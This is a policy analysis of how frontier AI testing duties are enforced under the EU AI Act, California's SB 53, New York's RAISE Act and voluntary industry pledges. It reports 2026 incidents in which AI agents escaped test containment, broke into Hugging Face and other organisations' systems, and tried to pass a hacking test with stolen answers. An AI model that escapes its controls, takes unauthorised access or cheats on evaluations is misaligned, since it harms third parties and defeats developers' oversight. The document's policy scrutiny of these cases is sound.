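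Standards bodies use income from sales to pay for their work. ISO and IEC responded to the 2024 judgment by asking the EU's General Court, late that year, to annul a Commission decision to release harmonised standards that included their material. CEN and CENELEC often adopt international standards word for word, so a text that the Commission has to disclose may be one that ISO sells worldwide. If ISO and IEC responded by keeping their AI standards out of European law, the EU and the rest of the world would be less likely to use the same tests.

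The Commission defends the European system as a way to obtain technical knowledge that legislators lack. It argues that it is reasonable for companies to take an active part in writing the standards because they are the main users. It also points out that it sets the task at the start and checks the result at the end, and that governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards. ANEC, the European consumer organisation, also welcomed one of the resulting standards, EN 18286, in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Its experts had contributed to that standard from the beginning.

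These safeguards work best for purely technical questions. But the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a committee that decides how to measure errors in recruitment software also influences which applicants the law protects. The Commission may have little say over that choice because it leaves technical content to the standards bodies. A standard that set danger thresholds for frontier models would raise the same problem with much higher stakes.

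Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy of JTC 21's work. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration by the Commission (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*). Two days later, the Ombudsman still called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had proposed a wider reform of European standardisation in October, but *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) describes its main aims as faster work and better representation of smaller companies.

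## Enforcement of testing duties on frontier developers

The EU's AI Act has required developers of frontier models to test them since August 2025, although the EU has no harmonised standard for these models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't. California has required large developers to publish their testing methods since January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. The EU and California laws both refer to standards, but neither names a test that developers must run.

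### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can add models trained with less computation, and a provider can argue that its own model does not belong.

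The provider must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing (red teaming). It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

Evaluation protocols must be both standardised and state of the art, which is hard to achieve because a protocol may be out of date by the time a committee has standardised it. No international standard for testing dangerous capabilities is finished, so the Commission could hardly punish a company for ignoring one. It could, however, argue that the company's tests fell well short of other leading developers' tests.

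### The code of practice

Until harmonised standards exist, Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice to show compliance. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories promise to run state-of-the-art evaluations for these risks and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They must also use outside evaluators unless they can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed.

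The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days if its model disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

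Meta still has to comply with Article 55 for any model that the article covers. A provider that does not follow the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its measures with the code and explain the gaps, and warns that the provider may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories get no presumption of conformity, but the Commission can take their commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The code is therefore likely to influence even companies that rejected it, since the Commission will refer to the code when it reads their explanations.

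### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments.

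The framework must describe the company's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", as quoted by the law firm Sidley. The bill does not prescribe any particular standards, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. A developer could probably satisfy this requirement with a paragraph on ISO/IEC 42001 and another on why it found no suitable test standard.

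Once a company has set out its testing methods, California's law requires it to follow them, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, pointed out. If a developer writes in its framework that it will run the tests in ISO/IEC 42119-8, running them becomes a legal duty for that company, even though the document itself is voluntary. However, the company can end that duty by changing its framework. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) explains that a large developer can make a material change if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to run "appropriate tests" is harder to break than a promise to allow 100 tries per task.

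International standards could also influence changes to the statute. The California Governor's Office (2025) says that the state's technology department must recommend updates to the law every year, and that these should draw on technical developments and international standards. The legislature would still have to pass any changes.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this light approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report published in November. They argue that regulating too early may lock in ineffective rules and that waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime by trusting companies to design their own practices and giving public bodies ways to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* calls the law a critical first step but says California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and better information on serious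 incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports.

So far California has mostly trusted developers to comply with SB 53 rather than checking that they do. At an August 2026 hearing of the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

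### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the 2026 amendments brought it close to SB 53. They removed the ban on risky releases, adopted SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and capped penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But New York gives companies less time to report an incident, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days, and its law creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

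Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a free-market think tank. The report argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and California's SB 53 was still in force a year later. The text of SB 53 published by CounselStack allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to California's, which companies could then follow instead. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law.

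### How a breach comes to light

Regulators depend heavily on companies to report their own problems, and the summer of 2026 showed how unreliable this can be. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had attacked its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the attack came from its own agents, which had left an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability and reached the internet. Anthropic then announced that its Claude models had got into three organisations' systems during tests.

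An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) attributes this to how the law defines a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds it recognises require actual harm, at minimum a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

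OpenAI's agents arguably deceived the company, since they tried to pass the test with stolen answers. The test was also meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real business. Arnold and Llerena think increased catastrophic risk is the hardest requirement to meet, because the incident caused limited financial damage and no injuries. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same words, so their laws have the same gap.

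Arnold and Llerena object that these laws require a report only once it is known whether a model was deceptive or how dangerous an incident was, although officials often need the report to find that out. California's Office of Emergency Services replied to such criticism that SB 53 was never intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This defence would be stronger if reports were burdensome, but Arnold and Llerena say the existing laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

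European officials said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to a story carried by Euronext. But the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not report an earlier escape in May, in which its models interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software packages. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the AI Act required OpenAI to report it. The AI Office's independent scientific advisers have also warned that many incidents may go unreported.

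Employees are another source of information. The Commission opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text focuses on employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed that colleagues had skipped a test might have to rely on other laws.

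A skipped or careless test is also much harder for outsiders to notice than a hack. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken into its systems, but if a company's testers gave a model ten tries when its framework promised a hundred, outsiders could find out only if the company kept records and someone had the power to demand them.

### Who can demand documents or test the model

The Commission has had that power since 2 August 2026. It can require documents and information from a provider and, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), interview company staff. If the documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can also evaluate the model. To do this, it can demand access through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the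 testing.

The European Commission's AI Office has few people to enforce testing duties. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that about 40 people worked on AI safety earlier in 2026. McNeil reported that the Commission was adding 38 more people to the office. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people just before the new powers took effect. These officials have to cover developers around the world. They have some practice, since the AI Office ran hacking tests in the third joint exercise of the international network of AI institutes.

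SB 53 gives no state agency a comparable right to test a model, and it does not require companies to hire outside auditors. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, these summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. Officials can learn from them what the company concluded, but cannot rerun the tests. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the OpenAI incident under his office's ordinary powers.

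METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, needed OpenAI's consent to produce the most detailed outside account of the incident. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited their inquiry to 18 days of activity from 26 June, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

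An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the OpenAI incident. He had an obvious interest in saying so while running for Congress, but under the bill, audits would at least not have depended on developers inviting auditors in.

### What sanctions follow

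The Commission can ask a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. Lawyers disagree about how strong this power is. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office could not restrict models from the European market and that its strongest power was to impose fines. Soares and McNeil both report that the office can cut off market access. The text of the Act explains some of the disagreement. Article 93 says the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict or recall a model, and Article 101 allows a fine if the provider does not comply. Scannell added that a restriction might achieve little if the model remained available on the internet. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could say it had shut down the offending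 model and moved to another.

The maximum fines differ enormously, as the table shows for a company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training threshold (operations) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
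| Maximum for the example company | €1.2 billion | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The example company earns €1.2 billion in about 11 days and €1 million in about 13 minutes. If a dollar is worth roughly a euro, California would have to prove 1,200 separate violations to reach the European maximum. If the fine were its only concern, a company that expected proper testing to delay a release by even a day would save money by skipping the tests and paying California's penalty. The European minimum cap of €15 million matters mainly to smaller developers, because 3% of turnover exceeds it once turnover passes €500 million.

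These are maximum fines, and the actual fines could be far lower. The Commission must set a proportionate fine, considering how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. A company may fear damage to its reputation, or the US consumer protection inquiries already under way, more than a state fine. A foreign regulator may have trouble collecting a fine from a company with few assets in its territory.

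None of these laws sets a score at which a model fails. A developer in California can therefore release a model that does alarmingly well on a biological weapons test without violating SB 53, provided that the developer's own framework allows the release and it reports honestly. In the EU, the same release might breach the duty to reduce systemic risks, but the Commission would have to show that the company's safeguards were inadequate, and it would have no common threshold to cite.

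### California's plans to toughen its law

OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face incident. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said these requirements could help OpenAI by raising costs for smaller rivals, but that the protections might be needed anyway. SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt most small developers from new duties on large ones, unless the legislature lowered it.

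On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53. The attorney general is a co-sponsor, and the bill still has to pass the legislature. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that supports the bill, lists its main changes as tougher enforcement, a lower training threshold of 10^25 operations, and "embedded evaluators". Evaluators inside a company could see how many tries its testers allowed and which tests they skipped, so the state would rely less on the company's own summaries.

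### The EU inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers to send requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026).

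On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had asked them for more detail on the breaches and whether any organisations in the EU were affected. It has not found that either company broke the law.

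The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market or into service. The incidents happened during internal tests, and Scannell told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service because it escaped. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around the moment a company places something on the market, so it does not fit unreleased models well.

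The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, however, and Hugging Face's servers were real. OpenAI had planned a contained test, so lawyers could argue over whether the exemption depends on what the company planned or what actually happened. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act could not create "a regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that leaves its controlled environment.

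The Commission told Soares that the duties of providers of advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. It told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed official who gave Euronews a narrower account: "We won't enforce in the testing phase". The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

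If the Act's duties cover a model's whole lifecycle, the Commission could ask whether a developer tested an unreleased model properly before giving it access to powerful tools. If they begin only after an escape with effects in Europe, a developer could run equally careless tests for months without the duties applying, as long as nothing went wrong. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's promise to look at each case separately was "not enough for legal certainty". He said legislators would have to update the Act if the exemption did cover these escapes.

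The exemption may matter less in OpenAI's case. MLex described the models that attacked Hugging Face as unreleased, but Arnold and Llerena call only one of the two unreleased and identify the other as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the Act did not yet apply to that model.

A broad reading of the Act could also discourage rigorous testing. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test to find out what the models could do, as good elicitation requires. A developer that feared a fine whenever such a test went wrong might test less aggressively and learn less about its models. The Commission could reduce this risk by penalising poor containment and late reporting while leaving companies free to run demanding tests in secure conditions.

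If the Commission finds that the exemption does not apply, it will have to decide whether the companies' risk assessments and containment were good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code of practice, so the Commission can hold them to the state of the art. That normally means comparing a company with its peers, but Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in 2026. The practice of leading developers is a poor measure of adequate containment if most of them have failed to contain their models.

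## Company pledges and industry self-regulation

Before any laws on frontier AI took effect, AI companies were already promising to test their models. A pledge is quick to make and can cover issues that legislators have not yet addressed. But a company that breaks a pledge usually loses only some goodwill, although it may also face claims that it misled consumers.

### What the pledges promised about testing

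| Pledge | Companies | Promise about testing |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Internal and external security tests before release |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Assess severe risks, set thresholds, and hold back a model that cannot be kept below them |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Monitor capabilities and alignment, with checks by an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
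| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Several, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | Build models that are safe and transparent "by design" |

In 2023 President Biden invited Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to announce eight commitments. Under the White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), independent experts would carry out part of the testing. The companies' fuller statement listed subjects for red teaming, including biological weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself. It applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other models then on sale. It did not specify how long testing should last, who counted as independent or what result should stop a release.

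In the Seoul commitments, made at an AI summit in South Korea, companies promised to publish the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, though each company chose its own. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

The Dumfries House Principles are vaguer. King Charles III invited AI companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that runs policy conferences, drafted ten principles over the following two months. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, signatories accept that humans must stay in control of AI systems and that models should be honest as well as safe. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Showing that a company had broken them would also be hard,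 because people disagree about how to measure a model's honesty.

### Agreements with government institutes

An agreement with a government institute is more concrete than a general pledge because it names a tester. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers backed a plan for governments to test models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had still not let Britain's AI Safety Institute do so.

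Government access to new models improved later in 2024. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The American and British institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. The institutes gave their findings to the companies, which decided whether to release the models.

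These agreements have expanded but remain voluntary. Britain's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, signed in July 2025, is expressly not legally binding. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers could give national security agencies early access to the models best at hacking. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). An institute that finds a serious problem may therefore still have to rely on the developer to act on it.

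### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 calls for more layers of checking than the earlier pledges. Trump posted the text on his social network, Truth Social, under the title "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The document is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is one page long, plus a page of signatures.

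The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
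- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the fixes.

None of these layers specifies a test or a pass mark. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could lead to common tests. For now, much of the accord describes existing practice. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the leading laboratories already had controls of the first kind, and that these failed in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

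Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord's text acknowledges that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei, who had called for slower development, and Zuckerberg both described the accord as a start. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts Amodei's caution with the reaction of David Sacks, a Trump adviser, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

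The accord had no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form their internal monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The December list of companies includes SpaceX instead of xAI, and Musk runs both.

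LaCasse calls these deadlines binding but adds that the consequences of missing them are unknown. Stan more accurately calls the pledges voluntary, since no court or regulator can enforce the dates themselves. A company could also meet every deadline without running a new test. It would only have to hire an auditor, which it would choose and pay itself, and write its own minimum standards, so six companies could end up with six different sets.

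### Scoring companies against their pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure compliance with the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored the public disclosures of the 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was 52%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

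A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of compliance. Some of those 11 companies may have protected their weights well without disclosing it, because security details help thieves. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

The 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments were supposed to publish their safety policies by February 2025, and 12 had done so by December of that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared those 12 policies. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and only seven included a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities during tests. Only eight gave conditions for halting development, although all 20 companies had promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not control.

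*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the same 12 policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria are demanding, and some, such as numerical limits on acceptable risk, may require estimates that no one can yet make for AI. Still, a company that combined the best practices found among the 12 policies would have scored 52%, which suggests that companies could improve a good deal by copying one another.

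These studies score documents, and a company can publish a lot while testing badly. OpenAI, for example, had the highest score in Wang and colleagues' study, but in September 2026 the New York Times reported, based on company emails, that its executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's summary of the report, the executives wanted faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

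When a pledge is vague, even a simple breach is hard to prove. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and did not publish detailed information about its safety tests for more than a month. Time reported that August that sixty British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The commitments called for transparency about testing but set no deadline for publishing test information with each release, so the delay alone could not settle the dispute.

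### What happened in the chemical industry

Researchers know more about self-regulation in the chemical industry because they could measure what companies did as well as what they published. In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the industry feared new laws and a lasting loss of public trust. By the end of the decade its main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had adopted the Responsible Care programme. Every member had to accept the programme's principles and codes of practice, which covered subjects such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. But members assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

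*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether companies in Responsible Care improved faster than companies outside it. The study used the reports of listed toxic chemical releases that American factories have had to file with the government since 1987. It covered chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

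Emissions fell across the industry, but members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving others to do the work that earns it.

The study was not an experiment, and members might have improved even more slowly without the programme. *Does Industry Self-regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addressed this by using statistical methods to account for which kinds of firms chose to join. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average compared with similar plants outside the programme. The association later began to require independent certification, so these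 results describe a weaker version of the programme.

The AI accord has some advantages over early Responsible Care. It calls for outside auditors from the start, and six companies can watch one another more easily than the members of a large trade association can. A disaster at one would also damage the rest. However, King and Lenox could identify the companies that lagged only because a law made factories report their emissions, whether or not they took part in the program. There is no similar public record of dangerous AI capabilities, or of how carefully each developer looked for them.

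### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would write common rules for the industry. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in a July 2026 essay that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. Rubio-Licht (2026) notes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the companies' talks began before the alarm over AI safety that September.

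OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body. Hassabis had written that funding would have to be substantial and would probably come mostly from industry, because large-scale tests need expensive computing power and staff whom AI companies also want to hire (quoted in The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). A body funded by the companies it tests would have more money than CAISSI, but would also have reason to please them.

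By late September the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a target date of the end of 2026 or early 2027. It no longer included a role for the government, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that version of the plan stalled when an executive order drafted by the White House did not win enough support within the administration. The three companies decided to go ahead by themselves in the same week that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI.

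Other reports add that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the authority's enforcement powers have not been set out. It is also unclear who besides the three founders would join, whether the authority would run tests itself, as Hassabis suggested, or only write standards, and what would happen to a member that released a model that had done badly in testing.

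Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected before these details emerged, accusing the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was about who writes them and whose interests they protect. As a smaller competitor, Gomez has an obvious stake in the answer, but his worry has precedent. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, an executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device also held a senior post on the society's boiler committee. He helped arrange a letter in the society's name suggesting that a new rival's device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen used it to win customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law. A committee of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic staff could do similar damage by writing a test that only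 the largest developers could afford to run.

### Why brokers obey FINRA

FINRA is a private non-profit, funded mainly by its members, but brokers have little choice about following its rules. US securities law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. A broker that FINRA expels generally has to leave the business.

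The government also supervises FINRA's rules. FINRA must file each proposed rule with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. The SEC publishes most proposals for comment and then approves or rejects them. FINRA can discipline firms that break the rules, and in 2021 it ordered Robinhood, an online broker, to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation. A disciplined firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

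| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms dealing with the public | No legal duty to join |
| Approval of rules | SEC | No government role |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not settled |
| Appeals | SEC, then a federal court | Not settled |
| Funding | Mainly member firms | Probably mostly AI companies |

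Like FINRA, which regulates US brokers, the AI companies write rules for their own industry. But they lack the legal backing that makes brokers obey FINRA's rules, and they cannot create it by agreement among themselves. Government supervision would also give them some protection from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising them. Competitors who agree on rules without such supervision have to be more careful to avoid antitrust violations.

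Compulsory membership came late even in finance. Congress allowed brokers to form a self-regulatory association in 1938, but membership in FINRA's predecessor was voluntary at first. Firms had a strong reason to join, because the law let members deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another. Congress made membership compulsory only in 1983. An AI authority could similarly offer its members benefits that outsiders need, such as shared information about attacks, but it would have to avoid the kind of exclusion that Gomez fears.

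FINRA's powers have also drawn a constitutional challenge. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a small broker in Utah, in a fast-track proceeding. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA, a private organisation, was using government power without the control by public officials that the Constitution requires. In November 2024, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not expel the firm before the SEC could review the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before any government official had looked at the case. The court refused to halt the rest of the proceeding, although one judge would have done so. It did not finally decide whether FINRA's structure is constitutional.

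A purely private AI authority would mostly avoid this problem because it would have no government power to misuse. If Congress later let it keep a developer's models off the market, *Alpine* suggests that a government agency would have to be able to review any such decision before it took effect.

### Voluntary or mandatory testing

Supporters of voluntary testing point first to its speed. The accord's first deadline falls about three months after the signing, while the EU's first harmonised standard for AI took more than three years. Legislators also struggle to keep up with the technology. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI. Companies can revise a pledge quickly, although this also makes it easy for them to weaken it.

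Their second argument is that the developers have the expertise, along with the models, the computing power and most of the people who know how to test them. Trump made a version of this argument when he said that the models were very complex and hard for an outsider to get into. Londono (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a self-regulatory standard and in many ways a positive step, but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

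The main argument against self-regulation is that developers can gain an advantage by testing less than their rivals. Suppose that thorough testing delays every new model by four weeks. No developer loses ground if all of them do it, but one that cuts its testing to a week reaches customers three weeks before its rivals, who will be tempted to do the same next time. The same prisoner's dilemma arises with pollution rules. Mandatory testing removes this temptation if the penalty is worth more than three weeks of sales, but a voluntary authority cannot impose a penalty on a developer that never joins.

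Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, criticised the accord, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in how developers compete would reduce the risks, because the American people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, also said in September that self-regulation was not enough. In December he asked Congress to create a separate AI regulator and make safety disclosures mandatory.

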